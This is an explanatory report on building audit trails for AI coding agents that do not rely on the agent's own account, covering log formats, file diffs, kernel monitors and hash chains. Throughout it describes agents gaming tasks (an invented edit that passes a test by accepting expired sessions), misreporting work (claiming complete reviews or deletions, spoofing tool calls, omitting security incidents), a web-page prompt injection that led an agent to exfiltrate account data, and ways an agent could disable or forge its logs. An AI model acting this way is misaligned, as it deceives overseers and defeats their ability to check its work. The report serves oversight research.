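# Describing what an AI agent did without relying on the agent's own account

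## What is an agent's audit trail, and what should a summary in it do?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a file editor or a command shell, reads the result and picks its next call. Programmers use agents to fix bugs, run tests and change settings because nobody has to watch each step. Afterwards, the programmer has a log. The log becomes an audit trail when someone other than the agent can use it to establish what happened. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines an *audit trail* as a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct and examine the events around an operation, from its beginning to its results.

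Agents' logs tend to contain two kinds of line. One is a label such as "Edit auth/session.py", which is exact but doesn't describe the change. The other is a sentence that the agent wrote, which is readable but comes from the party under review. How to produce a readable description of the change without relying on the agent's account is still an open problem. Researchers might use program analysis, a second language model that reads the change, or methods that interpret the numbers the agent's own model computes as it works, but none of these has solved the problem.

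People depend more on the log when they watch an agent less. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call this the reduced-supervision paradox, in which the work of checking an agent moves from the user to the software around the agent. Of the 63 public papers, manuals and policy documents on agent systems they reviewed, 37 clearly showed traces of what the agent did, and 4 clearly showed a check independent of the agent. They chose the sample by hand and it covers only what developers publish, so the gap between the two could be smaller in private practice.

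### One edit, from request to log entry

This report uses one invented example throughout. A web application has a failing test for its login sessions, and a programmer tells an agent to make the test pass. The file `auth/session.py` contains the function that checks whether a session is still valid. The function's last line is `return now < session.expires_at`, so a session is valid only before its expiry time.

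The model can't open this file. It only produces text, and an ordinary program around it, the harness, does the rest: it runs the model's requests and returns the results. (Shi and DiFranzo use the word more widely, for permissions, memory, policy checks and recovery as well.) Each request is a tool call, a structured message with a tool name and arguments. Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, the developer documentation for one widely used editing tool, sets out the exchange in detail, and the invented edit would go like this:

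1. The model sends a `view` call with the file's path. The harness reads the file and returns its contents with line numbers.
2. The model sends a `str_replace` call with the path, the old text and the new text.
3. The harness searches the file for the old text, which has to match down to the spaces and occur exactly once. If it finds no match, or several, it should return an error. Otherwise it makes the replacement and returns a confirmation, which in Anthropic's sample is "Successfully replaced text at exactly one location."
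4. The model reads the confirmation and writes the user an explanation of what it changed.

In step 3, the harness confirms that one string replaced another, but it has no information about what either string does. The only statement in the exchange about what the change means is the model's own, in step 4.

Comparing the file before and after gives the diff, the list of lines removed and added:

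```
-    return now < session.expires_at
+    GRACE = timedelta(days=30)
+    return now < session.expires_at + GRACE
```

The test now passes, but the application also accepts every expired session for 30 more days. If someone's session on a shared library computer ran out on 1 March, whoever sits down there on 30 March can still use it. The programmer asked for a passing test and almost certainly didn't want expired sessions to keep working.

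The harness then writes its log entry. The mechanical label, which fixed rules fill in from the tool call, is "Edit auth/session.py". The agent's account, meaning anything the agent itself writes about its action, is "Fix timing issue in session test". The account is accurate about the timing, but it mentions only a test, while the edit is in the code that decides who is logged in. A reader who saw both lines would still not learn about the 30 days.

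### The record and the description

The transcript is the full record of that exchange, with every message, tool call and result from the session in order. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world at the end. For example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the session example, the outcome is the changed file and a login check that behaves differently.

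The record is what the system captured of all this, and the description is what a reader is told about it. They fail in different ways, and most engineering work so far has gone into the record.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give the fullest account of what a good record needs. They distinguish accountability (an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and who was responsible), auditability (the system keeps enough trustworthy evidence to determine this) and auditing (reconstructing what happened). In one of their examples, a log records that an agent queried a database but omits the query's arguments and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action from the log. They also prove that if checking a rule requires a field that no relevant log entry contains, no one can decide from the log whether the agent kept the rule, however many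 events the log holds, and a description written afterwards can't honestly fill that gap.

A good record does not supply a description, though. Nian and colleagues consider whether interpretability should be a separate requirement and conclude that record fidelity, the share of required fields that survive for each action, largely captures it. That seems about right for an auditor who has an afternoon to study one incident, but wrong for someone scanning a day's log. The transcript of the session edit has perfect fidelity because it includes every character of the old and new text, but the scanning reader still sees "Edit auth/session.py".

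Protection against tampering has the same limit. Nian and colleagues rank it in four levels: no protection, append-only storage, entries chained by cryptographic hashes so that altering one breaks the links after it, and digital signatures that an outsider can verify. A signature on "Fix timing issue in session test" would prove that nobody had altered the sentence since the system signed it, but not that the sentence was a fair account of the edit.

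Some published guidance treats logging an agent's actions and showing them to users as separate jobs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outcomes and reasoning, and also to build interfaces through which users can inspect what the agent did for them. It does not specify what those interfaces should display. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a trade-press checklist for security chiefs, lists items including agent identity, timestamps, tool calls, model reasoning, and success or failure, but not a plain statement of what an action changed.

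Shi and DiFranzo add that one trace rarely suits every reader. A developer needs the full sequence with its errors, while a user needs the consequential actions and what can still be undone. They propose separate views for different readers, all tied to the same action identifier and the same source record. These links matter because they let a reader who doubts a description check it.

### What "without cooperation" means

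A description can depend on the agent to a greater or lesser degree, and it helps to fix three grades.

- Full cooperation: the agent writes the description. Commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to saved changes) and closing summaries belong here.
- Partial cooperation: another system writes the description but reads the agent's words while doing so. The usual case is a describer model, a second language model that describes the first one's action, working from the whole transcript.
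- No cooperation: the description rests only on the change itself, on its effects, or on the model's activations, the numbers computed inside the model as it processes each piece of text. The result is an independent description.

Full cooperation risks what Shi and DiFranzo call substitution, in which the system that acted also produces the explanation and validation that justify its action. Partial cooperation reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. A describer model that reads "Fix timing issue in session test" just before the diff may repeat that interpretation in better prose.

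Even in the last grade, where the describer sees only the diff, it still reads words the agent chose. The agent named the variable `GRACE`, which suggests a routine courtesy of a few minutes, and it could have added a comment about clock drift. Evidence from effects is harder to bias in this way. Given a session that expired yesterday, the old function returns false and the new one returns true, whatever the variable is called. Activations are not statements, but reading them requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model normally lack.

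"Without cooperation" means without relying on the agent's account. The agent always has some influence on the description, because it took the actions being described.

### What a description has to do

For the session edit, a good entry might be "Accepts login sessions for 30 days after they expire." It is short, and a programmer who saw it would stop scrolling. To get lines like that reliably, a description has to meet six requirements:

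- It is faithful, meaning that every statement in it is true of the action.
- It has good coverage, the share of the action's important effects that it mentions.
- A person can read it in seconds.
- Every action gets one, including those that nobody thought suspicious.
- It is affordable, in money and in delay, at that volume.
- The agent doesn't control it, either by writing it or by altering it later.

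Each of these requirements is easy to meet alone. "Edit auth/session.py" is perfectly faithful because it claims almost nothing, but it covers none of the effects. Each statement added to cover more of them could be wrong. Anyone can confirm "Adds 30 days to the expiry comparison" from the diff, but the reader has to work out the consequence. "Accepts login sessions for 30 days after they expire" is more useful because it states the consequence, but it would be false if some other part of the application rejected old sessions first, so writing it accurately requires knowledge from outside the edited lines.

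Fuller coverage also takes longer to read. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions in a working day. Reading the descriptions at five seconds a line would take nearly three hours, and reading the diffs at a minute each would take over 33 hours. The reader wants compression, but Shi and DiFranzo list compression as a danger in its own right because a concise summary can hide the point at which the decisive action occurred. Summarizing the whole session job as "made the failing test pass" would hide that point.

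Using a language model to describe every action takes money and time. Nian and colleagues report on a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a signed record, which adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. They put a typical language-model response at 1 to 30 seconds. For 2,000 actions, the interception adds about 17 seconds in total, while one model call per description adds between half an hour and almost 17 hours if the calls run one after another. Running the model calls in parallel, or after the work is done, reduces the wait but not the bill, and a description that arrives after an action can't be used to prevent it.

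A description that ignores the agent's words also loses most of the direct evidence about purpose. For example, the diff may not show whether the 30 days were carelessness or a deliberate shortcut. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026), a catalogue of design patterns for agent software, recommends that an audit trail record why the agent decided to act as well as what happened, and says this improves trust and compliance at some loss of performance. The agent is the obvious source for those reasons. It is probably sensible to store them in the record, marked as the agent's, and to keep them out of the statement of what the action did.

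A summary should describe every action, but some of what matters will only show across several of them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident agent logs, holds that the unit of harm is a sequence of actions rather than a single action. Nian and colleagues give an example that supports this. An agent queries customer records and then sends an email, and the log includes both actions. It doesn't show that a policy check had blocked a first version of the email, or that the agent then changed the content, retried and got a person's approval. Even with accurate descriptions of the query and the final email, an auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had followed the policy or found a way around it.

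### What the law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires that high-risk AI systems technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, monitoring it once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation by the organisations that use it. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. These include the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

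These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported that an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original 2 August deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices. Editing a login file does not by itself make a coding agent high-risk.

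Article 12 does not require a description in words. According to the appliedAI Institute's *record keeping* guide, the Act also gives no specific guidance on which data to record, and providers should work this out from their risk assessment and the system's intended purpose. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not satisfy the article where people and AI systems work together in high-risk settings, because many serious failures come from muddled delegation and oversight. This is an interpretation of the law, not a regulator's ruling. The paper proposes a fuller trace of the interaction between people and the system, but even a complete trace could give a reader only "Edit auth/session.py", with no description of what the edit changed.

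## Why is a tool name plus a file path not enough?

Ordinary logging tools today record something close to "Edit auth/session.py". Many use hooks, small programs that the harness runs before or after each tool call. An example in *Audit Logging*, a documentation page for the hook library captain-hook, stores four fields per event: the event type, the tool, the agent and the file. SafeDep's *Gryph* introduces a free logger that uses hooks in Claude Code, Cursor and other coding agents to save file reads, file writes and commands in a database on the programmer's machine. Another free tool, agentdiff, records which agent wrote which lines of a project. GitLab, a code-hosting company, has a beta dashboard that shows which agents ran, who used them and which projects they touched.

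These tools share no common format. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one as an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. The IETF lists the draft as an individual submission with no publication stream defined, so it is one person's proposal and not a standard. The IETF site also hosts a separate draft architecture for auditing agents, which would link intent, delegation, authorization and execution.

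| Source | Fields in the entry for an edit | Where a reader could find the change itself |
|---|---|---|
| captain-hook's example | event, tool, agent, file | nowhere in the log |
| SafeDep's Gryph | time, event number, agent, session, action, path, lines added and removed | a stored diff, on request |
| agentdiff | time, agent, model, session, tool, file, line numbers, start of the user's prompt | the project's version history |
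| GitLab's dashboard | agent, user, model, tools, project | the project's version history |
| Sharif's draft | 12 mandatory fields, with the tool name and a hash of the parameters as the detail of a tool call | a separate store, if the operator keeps one |

A reader would learn the least about an edit from Sharif's format. To protect personal data, the draft forbids raw inputs in the log and requires a hash of the tool call's parameters instead. A hash is a short code computed from data, and any change to the data produces a different code. The path is one of the parameters, so the entry for the session edit would contain the editing tool's name and a 64-character hash, but not the path. Someone who already had the parameters could check that they match the hash, but nobody could work out the edit from the hash alone.

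The optional fields in agentdiff add detail, but the agent supplies some of that detail. One sample entry gives the intent of a change as "security hardening" and its trust score as 92. The agent enters both values through a tool that agentdiff provides for the purpose, so they are part of the agent's own account, even though agentdiff can sign the structured record that contains them.

Mechanical labels are still useful because they take almost no compute to produce, and every tool call can have one. The same call always produces the same line, which makes the labels easy to count and search. Gryph flags access to files such as `.env`, where programmers often keep passwords, so a security team can list every logged read of one in the past week. A language model's summary of the same week might leave one out.

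### Different edits with the same label

Suppose that the agent had made this edit to the session file instead:

```
-    return now < session.expires_at
+    expiry = session.expires_at
+    return now < expiry
```

This edit only gives the expiry time a name, so the function returns the same result as before for every session, but the edit with `GRACE` keeps sessions valid for 30 days past their expiry time. Both edits are labeled "Edit auth/session.py". Gryph's line counts don't distinguish them because each edit adds two lines and removes one, and agentdiff's line numbers don't either because both edits replace the same line. A stricter rule that marks everything under `auth/` as sensitive would mark both edits.

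SafeDep gives a real example of the same problem. It searches a log for every time Claude Code modified files in the folder that holds its own agent instructions. The search returns 14 lines, each with a time, some identifiers, a shortened path and the line counts. Eight of them end in "+1 -1". Each of those edits could be a corrected spelling mistake or a new instruction to skip the tests, and the reader has to open the diffs to find out which.

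### Commands that hide the file action

An agent can edit a file without using an editing tool. It could write a script called `tidy.py` that makes the 30-day change, then run it from the shell. The log would contain "Write tidy.py" and "Bash", perhaps followed by `python tidy.py`, but the session file's name would not appear in either line.

The tools above vary in how well they handle this case. In captain-hook's example, the file field is empty when an event has no file attached. For Claude Code, agentdiff captures three editing tools but not the shell, so it would record the creation of the script but not its effect. Gryph logs the command and its exit code, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded or failed. The full command helps when it includes the change itself, but `python tidy.py` doesn't show what the script does, and the agent may delete the script afterwards.

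SafeDep's author built Gryph after watching Claude Code read a `.env` file and then run a one-line Python program. The program turned out to be harmless, as it only extracted information from a GitHub response, but the author had to work this out by hand.

Flagging every command that runs a script would not help much, because some of those scripts change no files. The flag would mark a harmless one-liner as well as `python tidy.py`, and someone would still have to investigate both.

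### Requests that differ from outcomes

A hook that runs before a tool call can only record the request. If a `str_replace` call fails because its old text doesn't match, a log of requests would still contain "Edit auth/session.py". This is uncommon. In the sessions discussed in the next section, 1.1% of requested file changes never succeeded. At that rate, though, an agent that requested 500 edits a day would leave five or six false lines in the log each day.

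A command's exit code doesn't reliably show whether it changed any files. The text-replacement command `sed` normally reports success even when it finds nothing to replace. A script that crashes halfway through a folder reports failure, although it has already changed half the files. Programs also change files that the command doesn't name. For example, installing a package with `npm install` usually rewrites the project's list of exact package versions.

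### Recording completions and comparing files

The simplest fix is to write one entry when the agent requests an action and another when the action ends. Sharif's draft has a field that marks each entry as written before, during or after execution. For high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, it requires an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent, and expects a second one afterwards. The earlier entry is useful even if the action fails. It shows that a permission check came before the action, and if the machine crashes, the auditor can look for a request with no second entry.

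In the draft, the outcome "success" in an entry written before execution means that the agent had permission to proceed. Someone who searched for successful actions without checking the timing field would count edits that later failed.

A completion entry still depends on what the tool reports about itself. To find out what happened to the files, the harness can compare them before and after:

1. Before the call, it computes a hash of every file in the project and stores the list, along with a copy of each file's contents.
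2. It runs the call and waits for it to finish.
3. It computes the hashes again. A path with a new hash is a changed file, a path that was not there before is a new file, and a missing path is a deletion.
4. For each changed file, it computes the diff from the stored copy and attaches it to the call.

With this fix, the entry for `python tidy.py` shows that `auth/session.py` changed and how, and the entry for a `sed` command that matched nothing shows no change.

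*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version of this method in a free research assistant for scientists. The program compares the agent's working folder before and after each command and records a hash of each changed file. It also labels each link between an action and a file by the evidence for it. The link is "observed" if the tool named the file or a clean comparison showed the change, "inferred" if a neighbouring action could have caused the change, and "declared" if the model's statement is the only evidence. The program never upgrades a declared link. This seems like a good design for any log that mixes evidence with the agent's statements.

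Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses some changes. To save time, the program checks only whether a file's size or modification time has changed, so it misses a rewrite that preserves both. If two actions finish before the first comparison runs, the program can't tell which one made which change. If a command finishes before the initial survey of the folder does, the program may not record its changes. It marks a comparison as incomplete above 20,000 files and doesn't yet record work on remote machines. The evaluation, run on the team's own company's product, scored the scientific work and not this log, so there is no measurement of how often the log is right.

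Comparing a folder before and after a command runs also misses changes that the command makes and then reverses, as well as effects outside the folder, such as a database update or a sent email.

### Recording from the operating system

Monitoring the operating system can fill some of these gaps. Programs normally ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs and connect to the network. On Linux, an administrator can use a technology called eBPF to attach small monitoring programs to the kernel, which checks that they are safe before running them. This monitoring works without the agent's cooperation, whichever tool the agent used.

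Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built *AgentSight*, a monitor that runs outside the agent's software, because "a single shell command escapes" tools that log inside it. When the agent starts a shell and the shell starts Python, AgentSight adds each new process to a tree with the agent at its root. It keeps only the events from that tree. It also intercepts the messages between the agent and its model, so it can match a request to the system activity that follows.

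In one test, hidden instructions on a web page made a coding agent send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server, disguised as a step in building a program. The monitoring tool AgentSight captured the whole sequence, from fetching the page to sending the file, and merged 521 events into 37. AgentSight slowed the work by 2.9% on average (0.4% to 4.9%) on three programming tasks, each run three times with the tool and three times without it.

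*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks what happens after the agent's own processes end. It attaches a marker to every file those processes write. The marker stays on the file after a rename and passes to any program that later reads the file. In the test, a script started by the agent wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated program then read it. Langfuse, which logs inside the agent's application, had no record of the later steps. Each of the monitor's two versions reconstructed the full chain in all 30 of its runs on each of two machines, with a slowdown of 0.2% to 3.5%. Cui and colleagues designed the workload to produce this chain, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not how much it would catch in ordinary use.

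Agent-Warden records an operation only once the kernel confirms that it succeeded. This avoids the false entries found in a log of requests, but it also means Agent-Warden doesn't record a blocked attempt to read a password file. An auditor would therefore want the harness's log of requests too. The monitor also misses some less common ways of writing to files, including memory mapping, in which a program changes a file as if it were part of its own memory.

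Neither system replaces comparing file contents, because the kernel events they use can show which process opened, wrote or renamed a file but don't include the old and new text. Kernel events therefore help identify what changed the session file, while the stored copies show how it changed. Zheng and colleagues say that low-level events are "meaningless noise" without the instructions that led to them, and they pass the combined trace to a second language model for interpretation.

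### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

All of this assumes that the agent can't edit the log. That is easy to get wrong on a programmer's own computer, where the agent's commands often run under the programmer's account. For example, agentdiff installs its Claude Code hook through a settings file in the programmer's home folder and also keeps its private signing key there. Unless the harness blocks access to those files, the agent could use a shell command to turn off the hook, or to read the key and sign a false entry.

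Brueckner and colleagues give their agent no tool that writes to the log, which they present as a central design choice. But the log is a plain text file in the project folder, and the agent can run commands with all the researcher's permissions, so it could presumably alter the log that way. Brueckner and colleagues recommend a container, a virtual machine or a separate user account for untrusted material, and the same separation would help protect the log.

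Sharif's draft lets an agent write its own records at the two lowest of its five trust levels, and recommends declaring that it has done so. From the third level up, it recommends that a separate component write them, such as a gateway that all the agent's requests pass through. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), another Internet-Draft, has the log's operator sign every entry. The agent doesn't have the operator's key, so it can't forge an entry. The entries should also come from actual calls, not from the model's reports of making them. In a review discussed in a later section, about 7% of transcripts contained some falsified tool calls.

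A company that runs both the agent and the recorder may well want an embarrassing entry to disappear, so Sharif's argument that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter records is too generous in that case. A stronger safeguard in the draft is to keep two copies of the log. The agent's operator can search one, while a compliance team or outside auditor controls the other, which accepts new entries but no changes. Someone compares the copies every hour or every day.

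Cui and colleagues assume that the agent hasn't gained control of the kernel, but an agent with full administrator rights could probably disable the kernel monitor. The monitor should therefore send its records off the machine soon after writing them.

### What a hash chain proves

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. In Sharif's version, each entry includes the hash of the complete entry before it:

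```
prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(record(N-1))
```

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The draft also specifies how to write out each record before hashing it, so that two programs always get the same hash from the same data.

Suppose the session edit is entry 41, and someone later changes its path to `tests/test_session.py`. The hash of entry 41 no longer matches the value stored in entry 42, and a checker that recomputes the chain from the beginning reports the break. To hide the change, the forger has to update the value stored in entry 42, which changes that entry's hash, then do the same for entry 43, and so on to the end of the log.

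Recomputing the hashes takes little work, unfortunately, because the hash function is public and Sharif's timings imply that 2,000 entries would take about a quarter of a second. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a proposal for controlling robots, points out that chaining alone doesn't stop an attacker from deleting the whole log or replacing it with a new chain. Cutting off the last 50 entries also leaves a valid chain. Sharif's draft recommends ending each session with a closing record that can include the number of entries, but anyone who can rewrite the log can also write a new closing record.

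The chain becomes useful when someone outside the forger's control holds a recent hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions from a separate machine, lets operators copy the latest hash to storage that doesn't allow changes. If the log later produces a different hash at that position, someone has altered the log. An attacker could still rewrite everything logged since the last copy, so the interval between copies matters. *AuthGuard-R* suggests copying the hash after every privileged action in high-risk settings, and at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator.

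Even with an outside copy, a chain can only protect the entries that reached it. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals for this reason. If a command never reached the recorder, the entries before and after it still link together. Comparing files can reveal some of these omissions. If the project's hashes at the start of call 42 differ from those at the end of call 41, the files changed in between, though the programmer may have changed them. Other omissions don't involve files, such as when the harness shortens a long conversation to make room. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording each time this happens, because it can drop a restriction that the user had set.

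Like a signature, a chain also can't show that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it.

Chaining at least takes little time and storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a median delay of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage per event. For the 2,000 daily actions in the earlier example, that is about a tenth of a second and one megabyte per day.

Under privacy law, people may have the right to have their data erased, but erasing a log entry breaks the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by chaining hashes of the sensitive contents and storing the contents separately, so an operator can erase the contents and still verify the chain. Once they are erased, the log still proves that an action took place, but nobody can use it to describe the action or to check an existing description.

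### What the repaired record contains

With all of these repairs in place, the entries for the two edits to the session file might look like this (the hashes are invented and shortened):

```
str_replace  completed  auth/session.py  +2 -1  9c41 -> 5e07  no other file changed
str_replace  completed  auth/session.py  +2 -1  9c41 -> d2b8  no other file changed
```

These entries are much better evidence than "Edit auth/session.py". They show that each edit happened and changed only this file. The stored copies give the exact characters, and comparing the chain with an outside copy of its latest hash would reveal later tampering. The same entries would have appeared if the agent had used a script.

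One of these edits keeps people logged in for 30 days after their sessions expire, and the other has no effect on anyone. The different hashes show only that the resulting files differ, and correcting a typo in a comment would change the hash just as much. The diff contains the text `timedelta(days=30)`, but the record doesn't include the possible consequence, which is that a stranger could use someone else's account on a library computer.

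## Why not let the agent describe its own actions?

The agent already has much of what the repaired record lacks. It had the user's request and it produced the new text, so a one-line description from it costs only a few extra words per call. Most coding agents write descriptions anyway, and these can enter the log in several places:

- an argument of the tool call, if the harness requires a "reason" or "summary" with each call
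- the commit message, or the description of a pull request (a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project)
- the agent's to-do list, when it marks an item complete
- the closing summary for the user
- the chain of thought, the text a model writes as reasoning before it answers or acts

The wording of the request affects what the agent writes. ConnectOnion's *An Action Is Not a Reason* describes a change to the company's agent software, in which each tool call originally had a field named `reason`. When an agent ran `uname -a` to identify a machine's operating system, it filled the field with a long sentence about needing to inspect the system because the user had asked about release readiness. The developers objected that the field presented a generated account of motivation as an observed fact. They renamed it `summary` and asked for a short action phrase, and the agent wrote "Check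 the operating system". The command and its output are still one click away, and a call without a summary gets a label derived from the tool's name. The new phrase still comes from the agent, but a reader can check it against the command.

A stricter design gives the shell tool three arguments: the command, a free-text reason, and a type from a fixed list of seven (collecting information, changing state, testing a hypothesis, verifying, setup, reverting, and cleanup). If the type or the reason is missing, the harness refuses to run the command. The type can record a purpose that the command doesn't show. For example, an agent might run the same test suite to check for a particular failure it expects or to confirm finished work. The agent also has to give its reason before it sees the result, so it can't adjust the reason to fit, but it can still write a plausible reason for a bad command.

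### Why the errors may coincide

People read an audit trail mainly to find actions that went wrong, and whatever made an action go wrong may also distort the agent's description of it. This can happen without any dishonesty. An agent that has misunderstood the task will describe its edit in terms of the misunderstanding. If training rewarded the appearance of success, it may have encouraged both the shortcut and the confident summary. An agent that is deliberately hiding something will also leave it out of the description.

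Suppose an agent makes 1,000 edits, of which 10 are outside its task. It describes the 990 ordinary edits correctly and admits 1 of the other 10. Its account is right for 99.1% of the edits but misses 9 of the 10 that matter.

Now suppose a different describer is also right 99.1% of the time, but its nine errors fall at random. On average, only 0.09 of them would affect the 10 edits outside the task, so a reader would nearly always learn about all 10. The two describers are equally accurate overall, but only the second is useful for oversight. Spot checks wouldn't reliably expose the problem either, because someone who compared 50 randomly chosen entries with their diffs would have about a 63% chance of finding no errors.

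The admission rate of 1 in 10 is made up, and the argument depends heavily on it. If agents admitted 9 of the 10, self-report would be an easy and fairly good form of oversight.

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) gives figures on how often agents disclosed one kind of security incident. In module shadowing, a program runs a file instead of the library it needs because the two have the same name. Agents triggered planted code this way in 62 trials, but their final reports mentioned the security issue in only 13 of them (21%). The agents had expressed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of the 62 trials, so ignorance doesn't explain all of the omissions. Some of the reports that mentioned the issue falsely denied that the code had run. Separate file-system logs preserved the evidence, even when the agent had deleted or overwritten the file that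 the planted code left behind.

This result shows that an agent can write about a problem during a session and then leave it out of the report. The attacks were planted, so 21% is not an estimate for ordinary work.

### Reports of work that the agent didn't do

An agent's report can be false about an action, an outcome or a state. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use business software, has separate labels for claiming an action that doesn't appear in the trace, claiming success against the evidence, and inventing a state, such as a file that doesn't exist. None of these labels requires judging the agent's motive. *MCAIR* (2026) also treats a false completion report as a mismatch between the report and the record, not as proof of intentional deception.

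Earlier experiments mostly gave agents tasks they couldn't finish. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), agents that couldn't open a file usually guessed or simulated an answer instead of reporting the failure. When a download failed, they often hid the failure and made up an answer that required the missing file. These results don't show whether agents also misreport tasks they could have finished.

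*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 models and five file-review tasks, such as a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. All the files for a task fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The prompts put no pressure on the agent to lie and asked it to report how it had scoped its review. A program then searched the transcript for text from each file and counted a file as touched if it found even one line that appeared in no other file.

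Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A second language model compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files and classified what the agent had disclosed. The researchers had also planted defects in the files, so they could measure what the reviews missed:

| What happened in the run | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
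| The agent touched every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| It skipped files and disclosed this | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| It skipped files and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| It skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, either because the agent claimed to have read everything or because it didn't disclose that it hadn't. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that disclosed the gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew the review was incomplete. When an agent falsely claimed to have read everything, readers had no such warning, even though these reviews missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of reviews in which the agent touched every file.

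More capable models were no more likely to disclose gaps in their reviews. Requiring agents to delegate to other agents increased the number of files they covered, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward a convincing report when the grader can't tell whether the work was done, but they didn't test this explanation. They note that OpenAI had earlier tried to reduce false claims by giving a model impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

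These rates shouldn't be applied to all agent work. The researchers designed the tasks to require thorough reading, partly because simpler tasks didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and refined the tasks mainly against one developer's model.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, found a lower rate among coding agents doing a different job, building or improving other agents. The builders' own records contradicted 6 of 42 final reports on new agents and 3 of 19 on attempts to improve existing ones. All nine claimed completion, and the records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure. This is tentative with so few reports, but it suggests that an overseer can give more weight to an agent's admission of failure than to its claim of success.

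In *AgentDecept* (2026), a model cleaning up a Gmail account ran out of queries and deleted nothing, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Another model added songs to a Spotify playlist but abandoned the removals the user had also requested. It reported the additions and marked the task complete. The additions were real, so a reader could detect the omission only by comparing the report with the original request.

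Agents in *DecepEval* (2026) misreported more often when their instructions urged them to report success than when the instructions were neutral. In one case, the agent recognized that the code was still defective but overstated what it had finished because it had been warned that an honest report would be penalized.

A false report can also lead to further actions. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent clicked a payment button and claimed to see a confirmation that didn't appear in the tool's output. It then created real calendar events from reservation details it had never observed.

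Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) studied users' reports of agent failures and classified 679 of them (10.3%) as cases where the agent misrepresented what it had done. One user had an agent update 15 files and later found that it hadn't updated one of the files it reported updating. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) found that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the problem episodes it identified in 20,574 real coding sessions. Both figures are shares of known problems, so neither is the probability that a given agent's report is false. The second paper also warns that an agent may appear not to have done a task because its tool calls took place outside the chat log.

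Sometimes an agent's false account is a faked record. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation into the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found clear evidence of spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts.

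### Claims of completion without proof

Often a log contains no evidence for or against the agent's claim. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) measured how often this happened in 45 real coding sessions at Intel, recorded between April and October 2026. These are the sessions in which 1.1% of requested file changes never succeeded. All 45 sessions came from one developer's computer and one product, GitHub Copilot's agent mode in VS Code.

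The sessions were divided into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. The agent edited code in 893 of them. An episode was marked as unverified if a set of rules detected no check after the last edit. Checks included compiling the code, running a test, running the changed script or opening the changed page in a browser.

The first version of the rules marked 42.1% of the episodes, partly because it missed informal checks, such as loading the changed code to see whether it produced an error. The fourth version marked 25.1%. The first author then examined 30 episodes with each label, and found that 25 of the "unverified" labels and 29 of the "verified" labels were correct. Khan and K S used these error rates to correct the estimate:

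```
0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 = 0.234
```

The first product is the share of episodes that the rules correctly marked as unverified. The second is the share that they mistakenly marked as verified. The corrected estimate is therefore 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%.

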